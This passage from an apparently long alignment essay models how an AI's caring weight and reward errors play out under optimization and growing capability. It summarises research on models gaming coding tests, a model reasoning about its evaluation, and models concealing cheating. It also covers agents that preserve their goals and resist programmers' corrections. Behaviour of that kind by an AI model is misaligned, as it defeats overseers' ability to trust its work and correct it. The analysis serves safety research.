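An extra unit is then worth 1/*x* to the project and *w*/*h* when given to people. The agent does best when these are equal, which gives people a share of *w*/(1 + *w*). They get half the resources at a weight of 1, a third at 0.5 and about 1 per cent at 0.01. They always get something, because ln *h* falls without limit as *h* approaches zero, so no gain to the project could make up for leaving them with nothing.

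It would be easy to conclude that diminishing returns protect people, but a small change in the formula removes the protection. Let the value be

*x* + *w* × ln(1 + *h*).

The first small amount given to people is now worth only *w* per unit, compared with 1 for the project, so the agent again gives nothing until *w* exceeds 1. Above that point, it gives *w* − 1 units, or 1 unit at a weight of 2. The threshold depends on how soon returns diminish, and it falls to 0.01 if they diminish a hundred times sooner, with ln(1 + 100*h*) in place of ln(1 + *h*).

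The project can have diminishing returns too. If the value is

ln(1 + *x*) + *w* × *h*,

the agent keeps resources for the project only until another unit there is worth less than *w*. It keeps 1/*w* − 1 units. At a weight of 0.5 it keeps a single unit and gives away 99. Below about 0.0099, it keeps everything.

| Caring weight | Units people get: *x* + *w* × *h* | ln *x* + *w* × ln *h* | *x* + *w* × ln(1 + *h*) | ln(1 + *x*) + *w* × *h* |
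|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 33 | 0 | 99 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 49.7 | 0 | 99.99 |
| 2 | 100 | 66.7 | 1 | 100 |

In all four columns, people get something only if the value of their first unit, multiplied by the caring weight, is greater than the value to the agent of the project's last unit. Programmers therefore can't tell from the weight alone whether a small deficit will be harmless. They would also need to know how quickly the agent loses interest in more of what it wants for itself.

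Total resources matter for the same reason. In the last column, an agent with a weight of 0.01 keeps 99 units however many it has, so it gives away 1 unit out of 100 but 9,901 out of 10,000. A project like earning the approval of everyone in a town might have this kind of ceiling, but calculating more digits of pi does not.

These results assume an agent that finds the exact best split. An agent that optimizes less thoroughly can give people more, and the amount depends heavily on how strongly it cares about them. Suppose the agent values the outcome at *x* + *w* × *h* and chooses each split with a probability proportional to e^(β × value), where β again measures how consistently it picks the better option. At a weight of 0.99, giving away all 100 units lowers the value by only 1, so an agent with β at 1 has only a slight preference for keeping them and gives people 42 units on average. At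 a weight of 0.5, it gives them 2.

As β rises, that difference comes to have little practical value. At a weight of 0.99, the average gift falls to 10 units when β is 10, 1 unit when β is 100 and 0.1 when β is 1,000. The agent's values haven't changed, but it has become better at acting on a slight preference that noise used to obscure. Under the rule ln *x* + *w* × ln *h*, by contrast, stronger optimization just brings the split closer to *w*/(1 + *w*).

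We can only guess which formula would describe an AI with Sympathy Reward. Diminishing returns on the human side seem likely, because the drive responds to how people feel, and the first food given to a starving person relieves far more distress than the hundredth meal. But the drive would have to respond to distress steeply enough to compete with the project. What a small share would mean for the people who received it is a separate question.

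### Features left out of the objective

Omitting something people care about from an agent's objective can be worse than giving it too little weight. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse an agent whose objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. In their model, people always prefer more of each attribute, but the attributes compete for limited resources, so they can't all increase indefinitely. The agent gradually changes the world to improve the attributes in its objective, which is its only connection to what people want.

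Their example is a system that recommends videos or articles. Its designers value the sum of four things: advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Well-being is hard to measure, so the designers reward the system only for revenue and engagement.

Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 3 each, and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 18. The system is designed to raise only revenue and engagement, and at first this increases the total. If all four reach 5, the total is 20, the highest possible. But the system continues past that point, lowering diversity and well-being until both are at zero and the other two are at about 7.1 each. The total is then about 14, which is lower than at the start.

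A low weight does much less damage in this example. If the designers included all four attributes but gave diversity and well-being only 90 per cent of their proper weight, the system would settle at a total of 19.97. At half weight, the total would be 19. The loss grows slowly at first and then faster, so this is a graded failure.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two general results. First, if the agent's changes to the world settle down, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its lowest possible value, which might still be tolerable. Second, optimizing any incomplete objective eventually pushes people's overall welfare below any given level if two conditions hold. The missing attribute must be able to fall far enough, and, roughly, endless gains in one thing must not make up for endless losses in another.

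The difference between a small weight and a missing one is clearest when value is logarithmic. Suppose people divide 2 units of resources between two things they value equally, and each thing is worth the natural logarithm of the amount it receives. An even split has a total value of 0. An AI that ignores the second thing can gain at most 0.69 on the first by taking resources from the second, but the loss on the second has no limit. If the AI instead gives the second thing half its proper weight, the total is −0.12. At a tenth of the proper weight the total is −1.11, and at a hundredth it is −3.24. The total falls steadily as the weight falls, but the loss is unlimited only when the weight is exactly zero.

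The theorem applies to objectives that leave something out, and it doesn't imply that every imperfect objective is ruinous. It also assumes that the agent optimizes indefinitely and that every attribute competes for the same resources. If people are willing to trade one attribute for another at a constant rate, an agent that ignores one of them may do them no harm.

An agent with Sympathy Reward but no Approval Reward has this kind of omission, because its reward covers how people feel but not what they want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result gives a more general reason for Byrnes's worry about forced bliss. As long as pleasure and freedom compete for anything, an agent that counts only pleasure will keep reducing people's freedom to increase their pleasure, however pleasant and free their lives are at the start.

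Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find that people can do better if the objective refers to the whole state of the world, or if they keep revising it as resources shift. In the recommender example, the designers could add well-being to the objective once well-being started to fall. This helps only if they notice in time and the system lets them make the change.

### Small errors everywhere and large errors in rare cases

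Mathematicians can guarantee a good result despite an imperfect objective, provided that the errors are small in the right sense. Suppose the AI's score for every possible outcome is within ε of the true value. Let *A* be the outcome the AI rates highest and *B* the one that is actually best. The true value of *A* is at most ε below its score, its score is at least as high as *B*'s, and *B*'s score is at most ε below its true value. Therefore

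true value of *A* ≥ true value of *B* − 2ε.

If outcomes run from 0 to 100 and the AI's score for each is off by at most 1, its choice is at most 2 points worse than the best one. This holds however hard the AI searches, so optimization pressure can't turn an error of this kind into a catastrophe.

The guarantee can hold and still leave the people affected with nothing. Suppose the programmers of the agent that divides 100 units by maximizing *x* + *w* × *h* meant to set the weight at 1 but set it at 0.99. Its scores are off by at most 1. The agent gives people nothing, and by the intended standard this loses nothing, because every split is worth exactly 100. The mistake was to count the agent's project as equal in importance to people, and the slip from 1 to 0.99 only exposed it. The effect of an error in a weight also grows with the amount being divided. With a billion units, the same slip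 can put a score off by 10 million.

The guarantee also requires accuracy for every outcome, including those nobody has imagined. Tests usually measure average error, which is a much weaker standard. Suppose an AI knows the exact value, between 0 and 100, of all but one of a million plans. The remaining plan is worth −100, but the AI scores it at 101. The AI's average error is about 0.0002. If it draws 1,000 plans at random, with repeats allowed, and picks the one it scores highest, it has a 0.1 per cent chance of choosing the terrible plan, so a test would almost certainly find nothing wrong. If it draws 100,000, the chance is about 10 per cent. At a million it is 63 per cent, and at 10 million it is nearly certain.

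In 2024, Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved that a low enough average error in a learned reward function guarantees a good outcome. But for any fixed average error, they could construct realistic training data from which an AI would learn a reward function that looked accurate and still led to bad behaviour when optimized. Penalties that keep an agent close to its earlier behaviour, a standard precaution in training language models, did not remove the problem.

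Errors can also grow before any planning begins. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) considers an AI that infers what people want from what they do, using a model of how people act on their wishes. If an adversary chooses the error in that model, even a tiny one can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Under further assumptions that the researchers consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. An engineered social drive would contain a similar step, because the AI would have to judge what people feel from what they say and do.

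### Whether human values are fragile

Yudkowsky has argued that human value is "fragile", so that losing one component could make the future worthless. He suggests that an AI whose values left out boredom might replay one perfect experience forever, and that one whose values left out contact with reality might put everyone into machines that feed them pleasant illusions. He has also suggested that if an AI built a future around a definition of worthwhile happiness, small changes to that definition would quickly destroy most of the future's value.

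Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that his examples all set a component to zero, which shows little about smaller changes. A human face with no nose looks badly wrong, but programs that learn to generate faces hardly ever leave out the nose, though a child drawing from memory might. Similarly, someone trying to write down human values might forget boredom, while an AI that learned them from a lot of data probably wouldn't leave it out. Grace says she can't think of a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic, and valuing satisfaction a little too much relative to joy doesn't sound like one.

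Grace also points out that people's values differ, and that one person's values might come out differently depending on how their reflection went, so good values must fill a region rather than a single point. She argues that if an AI's values fell within that region, its control of the future would be no worse in expectation than control by some other human. The important question is how close to human values an AI needs to be, and nobody knows the answer.

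Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, accept that small errors across all outcomes are harmless, for the reasons given by the ε guarantee, but they expect a different kind of error. A reward function trained on human judgements could be right in nearly every normal situation and still give a high score to one in which an AI tampers with every camera and sensor so that people believe all is well, because the function measures how things look to people. Its average error would be small, but a thorough search would find the case where it is completely wrong.

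They also think the comparison with faces fails. A program that generates faces only has to produce more examples like those it has seen, but people want a powerful AI to do things nobody has done before. The obvious way to go beyond the examples is to search for whatever scores highest. When researchers have searched for the image that a face detector rates as most face-like, the result hasn't looked like a face.

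Image generators don't work by maximizing a detector's score, so their success is some evidence that an AI can learn a complicated human concept without a gap in it. But an AI can understand what people value without wanting it. A brain-like AGI would get its wants from a reward function, and its planner would look for plans that scored highly. That is more like searching for whatever maximizes a detector's score than like generating an image, which weakens Grace's analogy for this kind of AI. Her point about zeros still holds, since both the logarithmic split and the recommender example suggest that giving something too little weight often does far less harm than giving it none.

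Carlsmith asks whether the argument for fragility would also rule out human control of the future. As he reconstructs it, two sets of values can agree in familiar situations but diverge when an agent searches a much larger space of possibilities, a problem called extremal Goodhart. He borrows Scott Alexander's example of a railway network where several lines share a track in the middle, so a passenger can board any of them, but split further out and end in different towns. Similarly, most moral systems approve of giving to charity and condemn stealing from the poor. But when pushed to extremes, a utilitarian system might recommend filling the universe with rats on heroin, and a religious one might have everybody sing hymns in jewelled cubes forever.

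People who agree about almost everything can still want very different futures. For example, classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. With unlimited power, the first group might fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer it empty. Carlsmith adds that some of his friends would be content with the pleasant illusions that Yudkowsky thinks would make the future worthless.

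If any difference in values were fatal under enough optimization, nobody could trust anyone else with the future, or even themselves after reading a book that changed them slightly. Carlsmith finds this hard to accept because he thinks many people would make a far better future than a typical misaligned AI would. He concludes that something in the general argument needs qualifying. Perhaps people's values would converge if they thought for long enough, though he notes that nobody has shown this. Or perhaps people's selfish wants can be satisfied with limited resources, leaving most for others, in which case he asks why the same couldn't be true of an AI. The agent that keeps 99 units and gives away the rest has wants of this kind.

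His essay is also a problem for Grace. People with different values live together fairly well, but other people, laws and limited resources have always stopped anyone from reshaping the whole world to fit their values exactly. The region of good values might therefore be wide under ordinary conditions and much narrower under extreme optimization. Human disagreement is good evidence about its width under ordinary conditions, but almost no evidence about its width under extreme optimization.

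Sympathy Reward could fail at the extremes in the same way. In ordinary life, how people feel is a decent guide to how well their lives are going, so an AI that cared about feelings would usually do what its programmers hoped. But a planner looking for the most pleasure would put people on a permanent heroin drip, a case that ordinary tests would not include.

### Whether sympathy wears down respect for norms

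Byrnes's remedy is to add Approval Reward, which gives an AI pride in following norms and respecting people's wishes. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, an imaginary pessimist doubts that this would keep working. Sympathy drives the AI towards an outcome, and its planner can look for any path that leads there. If respect for norms blocks the direct path, the AI may find a slower one. It might shift society's norms a little at a time, perhaps without intending to, until filling the universe with blissful matter no longer broke any of them.

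A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the AI scores a change in norms by adding 1 out of sympathy for each unit the norms move toward the outcome it wants, which is 100 units away, and subtracting *d*² out of respect for norms, where *d* is the size of the change. Moving all the way at once would add 100 and subtract 10,000, so the AI refuses. A thousand changes of 0.1 would also add 100, but would subtract only 0.01 each, or 10 in total. An AI that compared each change only with the previous day's norms would go ahead.

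The optimist in Byrnes's dialogue replies that this treats the AI's respect for norms as stupid. An AI able to plan a thousand steps would also notice where they led, and its respect for norms would lead it to reject the whole series. In the calculation, an AI that measured the change from the original norms would assign a penalty of 10,000 to either route and refuse both. The optimist says human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single very powerful AI could look ahead.

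However, Byrnes worries that an AI with its original values locked in could never improve on them, and might behave badly once new technology had changed what those values meant in practice. He leans towards leaving the values open and trusting the AI's foresight to protect what matters to it. This relies heavily on foresight, because an AI that allowed some drift that looked like moral progress would need a way to tell progress from the slow path to bliss.

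The pessimist also objects that the optimist's plan makes conflicting demands. Respect for norms is supposed to restrain the AI because it isn't about outcomes, yet the AI must also care about outcomes decades away. The optimist suggests that pride can supply both motives. People think of their lives as stories and care what sort of influence they have on the world, so an AI might want both to be decent today and to have led people somewhere good. The pessimist replies that these two wishes will sometimes conflict, and that nothing guarantees the long-term one will affect the AI's behavior enough. Neither has evidence, and the optimist claims only that the plan might work.

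People's reluctance to force bliss on one another supports the optimist in the short run. The pessimist then argues only about the long run, suggesting that human culture is also slowly heading towards easy pleasure. Speaking for himself, Byrnes concludes that the pessimist was wrong to call the problem unsolvable in principle. He still thinks it could make the plan fail, and that programmers would have to get the balance between the drives right.

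That balance is the workable range described earlier, between sympathy too weak to matter and sympathy strong enough to override everything else. Suppose an ordinary act of help gives someone 10 units of pleasure and the AI loses 2 units by helping. The AI helps if its weight on other people's pleasure is above 0.2. Keeping someone drugged by force gives them 100 units of pleasure but violates their wishes by 500, as in the earlier example. If the AI counts the violation in full, it uses force only when its weight on pleasure is above 5. Programmers could choose any weight between 0.2 and 5, and a weight of 1 would leave plenty of room for error on both sides.

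When the AI searches harder, it discovers that it can talk people into accepting the drug, which gives them 1,000 units of pleasure and registers as a violation of only 100. The upper limit drops from 5 to 0.1, below the lower limit of 0.2, so no setting works. The search may also uncover easier ways to help. If the AI now loses only 0.5 by each act of help, the lower limit falls to 0.05, and settings between 0.05 and 0.1 work. But the programmers chose 1, ten times the new upper limit. They could have avoided this by designing the AI's respect for people's wishes so that this persuasion registered as a full violation.

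## What changes when the agent becomes more capable

More thorough search helps an agent find better plans among those it can already carry out, while greater capability adds new plans, including some that people would previously have stopped. An agent that has always cared slightly too little about people may do them no harm for years because it has no way to benefit from harming them, and then gain one as it becomes more capable.

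### A caring weight that never changes

Suppose programmers intended an agent to have a caring weight of 1, but its actual weight is 0.9. While the agent is weak, its best harmful option gains it 0.5 units for each unit of harm to people, and the agent refuses because 0.5 is less than 0.9. Once the agent is strong, its best harmful option gains it 2 units for each unit of harm, and the agent accepts. An observer would see a well-behaved agent start harming people, although its caring weight stayed at 0.9.

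The numbers could arise, for example, from a fraud that brings in 24 units and costs its victims 12. The weak agent loses 2 units to effort and faces an 80 per cent chance of a penalty of 20, so its expected gain is 24 − 2 − 16 = 6, half the harm. The strong agent commits the same fraud without effort or any risk of being caught, so it gains 24, twice the harm.

The missing 0.1 matters less here than it seems to, because an agent with the intended weight of 1 would also accept 2 units of gain for each unit of harm. If the ratio of gain to harm started at 0.5 and doubled every year, the agent with a weight of 0.9 would begin doing harm after about ten months, and the agent with a weight of 1 after twelve. An agent with a weight of 3 would still refuse at a ratio of 2, and so would one whose weight had slipped to 2.7. People's safety depends on how far the weight exceeds the largest temptation,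 so programmers who expected an agent to grow stronger would need to aim well above 1 or give it some other reason to refuse.

Good behaviour in the first stage is weak evidence of good behaviour in the second. An agent that refuses every temptation with a ratio up to 0.5 could have any weight above 0.5, so agents with weights of 0.6, 0.9 and 3 would all have perfect records. More tests of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. Testers could stage a larger temptation, such as a simulated company whose accounts nobody seems to check, but the agent would have to believe it was real. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, observed that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often seemed aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment.

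Variety among the agent's choices softens the failure but doesn't remove its starting point. Suppose its harmful options have ratios spread evenly from 0 to a maximum *c*, which rises with capability. The agent takes none of them until *c* passes 0.9. After that,

share of harmful options taken = 1 − 0.9/*c*,

which is 10 per cent when *c* is 1, 40 per cent at 1.5 and 55 per cent at 2. Programmers who raised capability in small steps might notice the first few harmful acts and stop. They would get no such warning if *c* went straight from 0.5 to 2, or if the first profitable harm was irreversible.

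### Whether norms depend on the chance of getting caught

The weak agent refrains from the fraud mainly because it fears the penalty. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes's imaginary pessimist suspects that much of human decency works this way. The pessimist thinks Approval Reward can produce cooperation among people of similar power because they can catch and shame one another. Byrnes, who is unusually scrupulous about honesty, uses himself as an example. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. He pictures this only because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. A very powerful AI could think of lies that nobody would detect, so it would have no reason to fear getting caught.

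In reply, the optimist points out that Byrnes worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. Yet when he is confident he is right, he hardly minds disagreeing with people in public, even though he knows they will think less of him. If he mainly feared disapproval, public disagreement should bother him more than getting caught in a lie. The optimist concludes that Byrnes takes pride in being honest and correct, and dreads failing at this even in private.

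The two positions predict different behaviour as the chance of detection falls. Suppose a lie gains the agent 5 units, getting caught costs it 100 units of shame, and lying costs it some amount of pride whether or not anyone finds out. It lies when

5 > 100 × chance of detection + cost to pride.

With no pride, the agent stays honest while the chance of detection is above 5 per cent. If pride subtracts 3 from the value of lying, the agent stays honest down to 2 per cent. If pride subtracts 8, it never tells this lie. Programmers could reduce that penalty from 8 to 6 without any effect, but at 4 the agent would lie once detection became unlikely enough. A penalty of 8 is too small to prevent a lie that gains the agent 50, so the penalty has to grow with the seriousness of the act for pride to withstand larger temptations as well as secrecy.

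The pessimist then retreats to a subtler claim, that perhaps people can act from pride for a while but need occasional real approval or exposure to keep it working properly. People who are cut off from others sometimes start behaving badly, as do people with unchecked power. This would fit Byrnes's view that a learned desire lasts only while it keeps predicting reward. The optimist suggests finding the mechanism that makes people need this contact and building the AI without it.

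The pessimist doubts that this is possible, whether or not the AI keeps learning what honesty means. If it keeps updating its sense of honesty from new examples, it will eventually meet situations where the examples no longer match what its programmers meant. If it stops, its understanding of the world will still change, until the old sense of honesty no longer means what it did. Byrnes thinks human societies face this problem too, so he does not take it as proof that a solution is impossible.

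Byrnes thinks some motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but that this is "not automatic" and depends on where the pride comes from. A man might become a proud wine connoisseur because people he admires love wine, or because he already loved drinking it. Byrnes has more hope for pride that grows out of enjoyment, which is why he wants an AI that delights in understanding. A merely cautious AI would be a poor substitute, because it would wait until it had a really good plan.

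The evidence for all this is one man's introspection, and he says he may not be typical. He has also never been in a position where nobody could catch him, so he can't know from experience what he would do.

### What power does to people

In the fraud example, becoming more capable doesn't change how much the agent cares. If power also made an agent care less, the result would be worse than in the example. Psychologists have some evidence that power has this effect on people.

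The review *On power and its corrupting effects* links power to less compassion, less empathic concern and less accurate reading of other people's expressions. But very little of the evidence measures compassion directly. *Epidemiology of compassion*, a review of what predicts compassion, includes only one study of social power, by Gerben van Kleef and colleagues (2008). In that study, strangers told each other about experiences that had made them suffer. Participants who felt more powerful reported less compassion, and their compassion didn't rise with the other person's distress as it did among those who felt less powerful. The researchers measured how powerful participants felt rather than assigning them power, so unsympathetic people may simply tend to feel powerful.

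Experimenters can get round this by making people feel powerful, usually by asking them to write about a time when they had power over someone. In 2006, Adam Galinsky and colleagues used this method, then asked participants to draw a letter E on their foreheads. Of those who had recalled having power, 33 per cent drew it backwards from an onlooker's point of view, compared with 12 per cent of those who had recalled being under someone else's power. The study had 57 participants, so the difference amounts to a few people, and drawing a letter is a very indirect measure of compassion.

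*On power and its corrupting effects* also describes an experiment that used magnetic stimulation to measure how strongly the brain mirrors another person's movements. Participants with more power showed weaker mirroring, and the relationship appeared to be linear. That hints at a gradual change with no threshold, although the experiment measured responses to another person's movements, not to their suffering.

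Other results suggest the opposite. In 2009, Marianne Schmid Mast and colleagues reported several experiments in which people with more power judged others' feelings more accurately. *On power and its corrupting effects* links higher social class to weaker brain responses to others' pain, but in 2015 Martin Korndörfer and colleagues analysed large representative surveys and mostly found that people of higher social class gave and volunteered more. Small studies of felt power have also been hard to replicate. In 2010, Dana Carney and colleagues reported from 42 participants that expansive postures changed people's hormones and willingness to take risks, but in 2015 Eva Ranehill and colleagues found neither effect in 200 participants. Posture is a different manipulation from writing about power, but the failed replication is a reason to be wary of the forehead result.

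Experiments with real money come closer to the question about AI. In 2015, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let leaders decide how much they and their followers would be paid, including in ways that raised the leaders' own earnings but left the group as a whole with less. In a study of 478 people, leaders did this more when they had more followers and when they had more options to choose from. In a second study, people who scored high on honesty began by taking less, but honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power. These leaders may not have come to care less. More options can only improve the best available ratio of gain to harm, so we would expect much the same result even if their caring weight stayed fixed.

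The effect of power may also depend on what someone is like beforehand. In 2012, Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found that feeling powerful made people more selfish if being moral mattered little to their self-image, and less selfish if it mattered a lot. If that is right, power could widen a small difference in pride, so two AIs that behaved almost identically while weak might behave very differently once strong. But the study compared two broad kinds of people, so it can't show how small a difference would be enough to have this effect.

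Whether any of this would carry over to an AI depends on the mechanism. Van Kleef and colleagues attributed their result partly to powerful people being less interested in forming a relationship with the person they were talking to. Another possible mechanism comes from Byrnes's idea that arousal multiplies sympathy. Someone who can no longer help or hurt us may stop being exciting to think about. If so, power would reduce the multiplier, and programmers who copied this part of the brain would copy the weakness too. They might avoid it by making the multiplier independent of how useful or threatening a person is.

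Historical rulers are more extreme cases of power but much worse evidence. The pessimist cites the saying that absolute power corrupts absolutely, and the optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about thirty years and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. One such ruler is enough to show that great power doesn't ruin everyone. But we can't learn from rulers how often it does, because ruthless people are more likely to seek power and to win it. Hereditary monarchs are a slightly better sample, since they inherited power, though they also grew up expecting to rule. A cruel ruler may also have been just as callous in youth, without the power to act on it. And every ruler so far has depended on soldiers, officials and food grown by other people, so none has been in the position of an AI that needed nobody.

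### Larger agents with the wrong reward

Computer scientists, unlike historians, can give the same flawed motive to agents of different ability. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made the first systematic study of this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine slightly wrong reward functions for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic and playing a video game. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each function and scored the results by the reward they had intended.

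In one traffic task, the researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Small networks let a car merge onto the motorway, which briefly slowed the cars around it. Larger networks stopped the car permanently on the slip road. The average speed rose because the many cars on the motorway never had to slow down, but the average journey got longer because people were stuck behind the stopped car. The smaller networks' behaviour would not have led an observer to expect this.

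True performance fell as networks grew in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. In the fifth, larger networks gradually gave the diabetic more insulin, which lowered the medical risk but cost more than it saved. The researchers concluded that extrapolating from weaker agents is unreliable. They also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing them with a trusted smaller one, but each detector did little better than chance on at least one task.

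The type of error mattered. Four of the nine reward functions included everything the researchers cared about but gave one part too little weight, and only one of these produced a decline as networks grew. Four of the other five, which measured the wrong thing or measured it in the wrong place, produced a decline. This agrees with the earlier results on optimization pressure, where a low weight did less damage than a missing one, though nine cases are too few to be sure. One of the three low weights that seemed harmless was in the video game, and there the agent's true performance eventually fell when the researchers trained it for longer.

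A separate agent learned from scratch at each size, so the experiment couldn't have detected whether an AI that learned good habits while it was small would keep some of them as it grew.

### Language models that exploit their tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often language models cheat on programming tasks by altering the tests for existing tasks to contradict the written instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating. On realistic software projects, more capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, cheated on 54 per cent of one set of tasks and 76 per cent of another. But newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92 per cent to 1 per cent on a set of simpler tasks, and letting it stop and ask for a human cut its rate from 54 per cent to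 9 per cent on the software projects.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found no significant overall trend in cheating over time, but cheating declined among Anthropic's reasoning models as they improved. This may be because models cheat less on problems they have learned to solve. Gabor and colleagues couldn't rule out that the cheating had moved to harder tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gives this some support, since most of the models it covers cheated more as tasks got harder. If so, a developer who kept using the same test would see cheating fall steadily even if the model was just as willing to cheat as before.

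The most encouraging result comes from *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), which gave coding agents visible tests of individual features and hidden tests of whether the features worked together. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, and stronger models did better on the hidden ones, so the gap between the two scores shrank with capability, though never to zero. However, weak models may have large gaps because they write bad code, not because they are more willing to cheat. The gap also widened with the length of the program, growing by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase among the worst tenth of runs. If people give stronger models bigger jobs, the two effects will work in opposite directions.

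Differences in training may explain how often models cheat better than differences in ability do. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero cheated 13.9 per cent of the time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of this research, notes that DeepSeek-V3, a closely related model without R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, cheated only 0.6 per cent of the time. The survey draws no general conclusion about scale from comparisons between models.

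Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tracked individual models as they trained on programming tasks whose tests they could trick. In the model they studied most closely, the share of solutions that worked peaked at 49 per cent and then fell to 12, while cheating rose to about 65 per cent. Before cheating became common, the model got better at judging whether a solution was correct, then at predicting what the tests would accept, and then at reasoning about how to exploit them. Its answers to questions testing these abilities predicted later cheating while the visible rate was still low. When Beigi and colleagues switched to a reward that the model couldn't trick, it stopped cheating openly but kept the abilities, and cheating returned quickly once they restored the flawed tests. Testers might therefore get some warning of a threshold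 failure by measuring what an agent knows about its opportunities to cheat as well as what it does.

A capable model could also hide its cheating. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested the same way, but was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. A drop in visible cheating is therefore hard to interpret, and becomes harder to interpret as models improve.

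### When greater capability helps

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that greater capability should make some failures less likely. Many famous examples of AI systems pursuing the wrong goal involve very simple agents, such as one that learned to collect keys instead of using them to open chests. A system that has learned from a wide range of human writing can explain why that would be a mistake. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer sooner, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

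Better understanding helps with some defects more than others. An AI that misreads people's feelings will treat people better as it learns to read those feelings accurately, as the food-sharing simulations suggested. But better understanding doesn't raise a caring weight of 0.9, and an AI can also use it to manipulate people.

Thorstad also writes that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other people, fairness and the law. He thinks an AI would seek catastrophic amounts of power only if it was badly misaligned, for instance if it valued some goal so much that an achievable amount of it could outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity. Valuing green tea slightly too much wouldn't be enough. But what is achievable depends on capability. The agent with a weight of 0.9 doesn't fit Thorstad's description while it can gain only half as much as the harm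 it does, but fits it once it can gain twice as much as that harm.

A more capable agent also gives up less to help others. A weak agent might have to give up 12 units to save someone from a loss of 10, so it wouldn't help even if it gave that person's loss a weight of 0.9. If a strong agent has to give up only 0.1, a weight of 0.02 is enough for it to help.

Whether a stronger agent does more harm depends on how much better its harmful plans are than its harmless ones. Suppose a weak agent's best harmful plan gains it 8 units and does 12 units of harm, while its best harmless plan gains it 2. The harmful plan is better by 6, or 0.5 per unit of harm, so an agent that gives each unit of harm a weight of 0.9 chooses the harmless plan. If greater capability quadruples both gains, to 32 and 8, the harmful plan's advantage rises to 24, or 2 per unit of harm. The same agent now chooses the harmful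 plan, even though both gains grew by the same factor.

The opposite happens if the agent soon has all it wants. If it has no use for more than 9 units, the stronger agent gets 9 from the harmful plan and 8 from the harmless one. The harmful plan's advantage is only 1 unit, or 0.08 per unit of harm, so even an agent that cared very little would choose the harmless plan.

With a limit of 16 units, the agent is dangerous only for a time. At first, the harmful plan gains 8 and the harmless plan gains 2, and the agent chooses the harmless one. When its capability doubles, the plans gain 16 and 4. The harmful plan's advantage is then 1 for each unit of harm, and the agent chooses it. When capability doubles again, the harmful plan still gains 16 but the harmless one gains 8, so the advantage falls to 0.67 per unit of harm and the agent returns to the harmless plan. People would benefit from that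 return only if they had survived the middle stage with their freedom intact.

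## Whether self-modification enlarges or repairs a deficit

An AI that can rewrite its own code could change how much it cares about people. So could an AI that keeps learning, even if it never decides to change. If its programmers intended a caring weight of 1 but it starts at 0.9, the weight might stay there, rise to 1 or fall to 0.

### Why an agent would keep its present aims

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argues that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions, which assign a value to each possible outcome, from change. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his talk on the paper, he imagines a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books. It would then work against everything it used to want, so an agent that foresaw this would resist the change.

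The same reasoning implies that an agent would keep a slight deficit. Take the agent that faces 100 varied acts, each costing a person 12, and let it choose a new caring weight beforehand. If its present weight is 0.9, it will judge that a new weight *v* makes its future choices worse by

600(*v* − 0.9)².

If the agent raised its weight from 0.9 to 1, it would turn down ten acts that it now considers worth doing, a loss of 6 units by its present standards. If it lowered the weight to 0.8, it would do ten acts that it now considers too harmful, also a loss of 6 units. It therefore keeps the weight at 0.9 and resists repair as strongly as further decline.

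*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when the argument holds by comparing three kinds of agent that can rewrite themselves in any way at any time. Its example is an AI that plays chess through a text interface and, because of a bug, can replace its utility function with one that gives every outcome the highest score.

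A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by whatever utility function it will have then, so it makes the replacement and stops caring about chess. An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its present utility function but doesn't foresee that rewriting itself will change its later behavior, so it is indifferent to the replacement and might make it by accident. A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function, but it foresees that its future self would play worse chess, so it declines. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that plans perfectly will make only changes that are harmless by its original utility function.

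If those standards are wrong, the agent will resist programmers who try to correct them. If its programmers meant it to learn its aims gradually, it may even turn itself into an agent that no longer learns.

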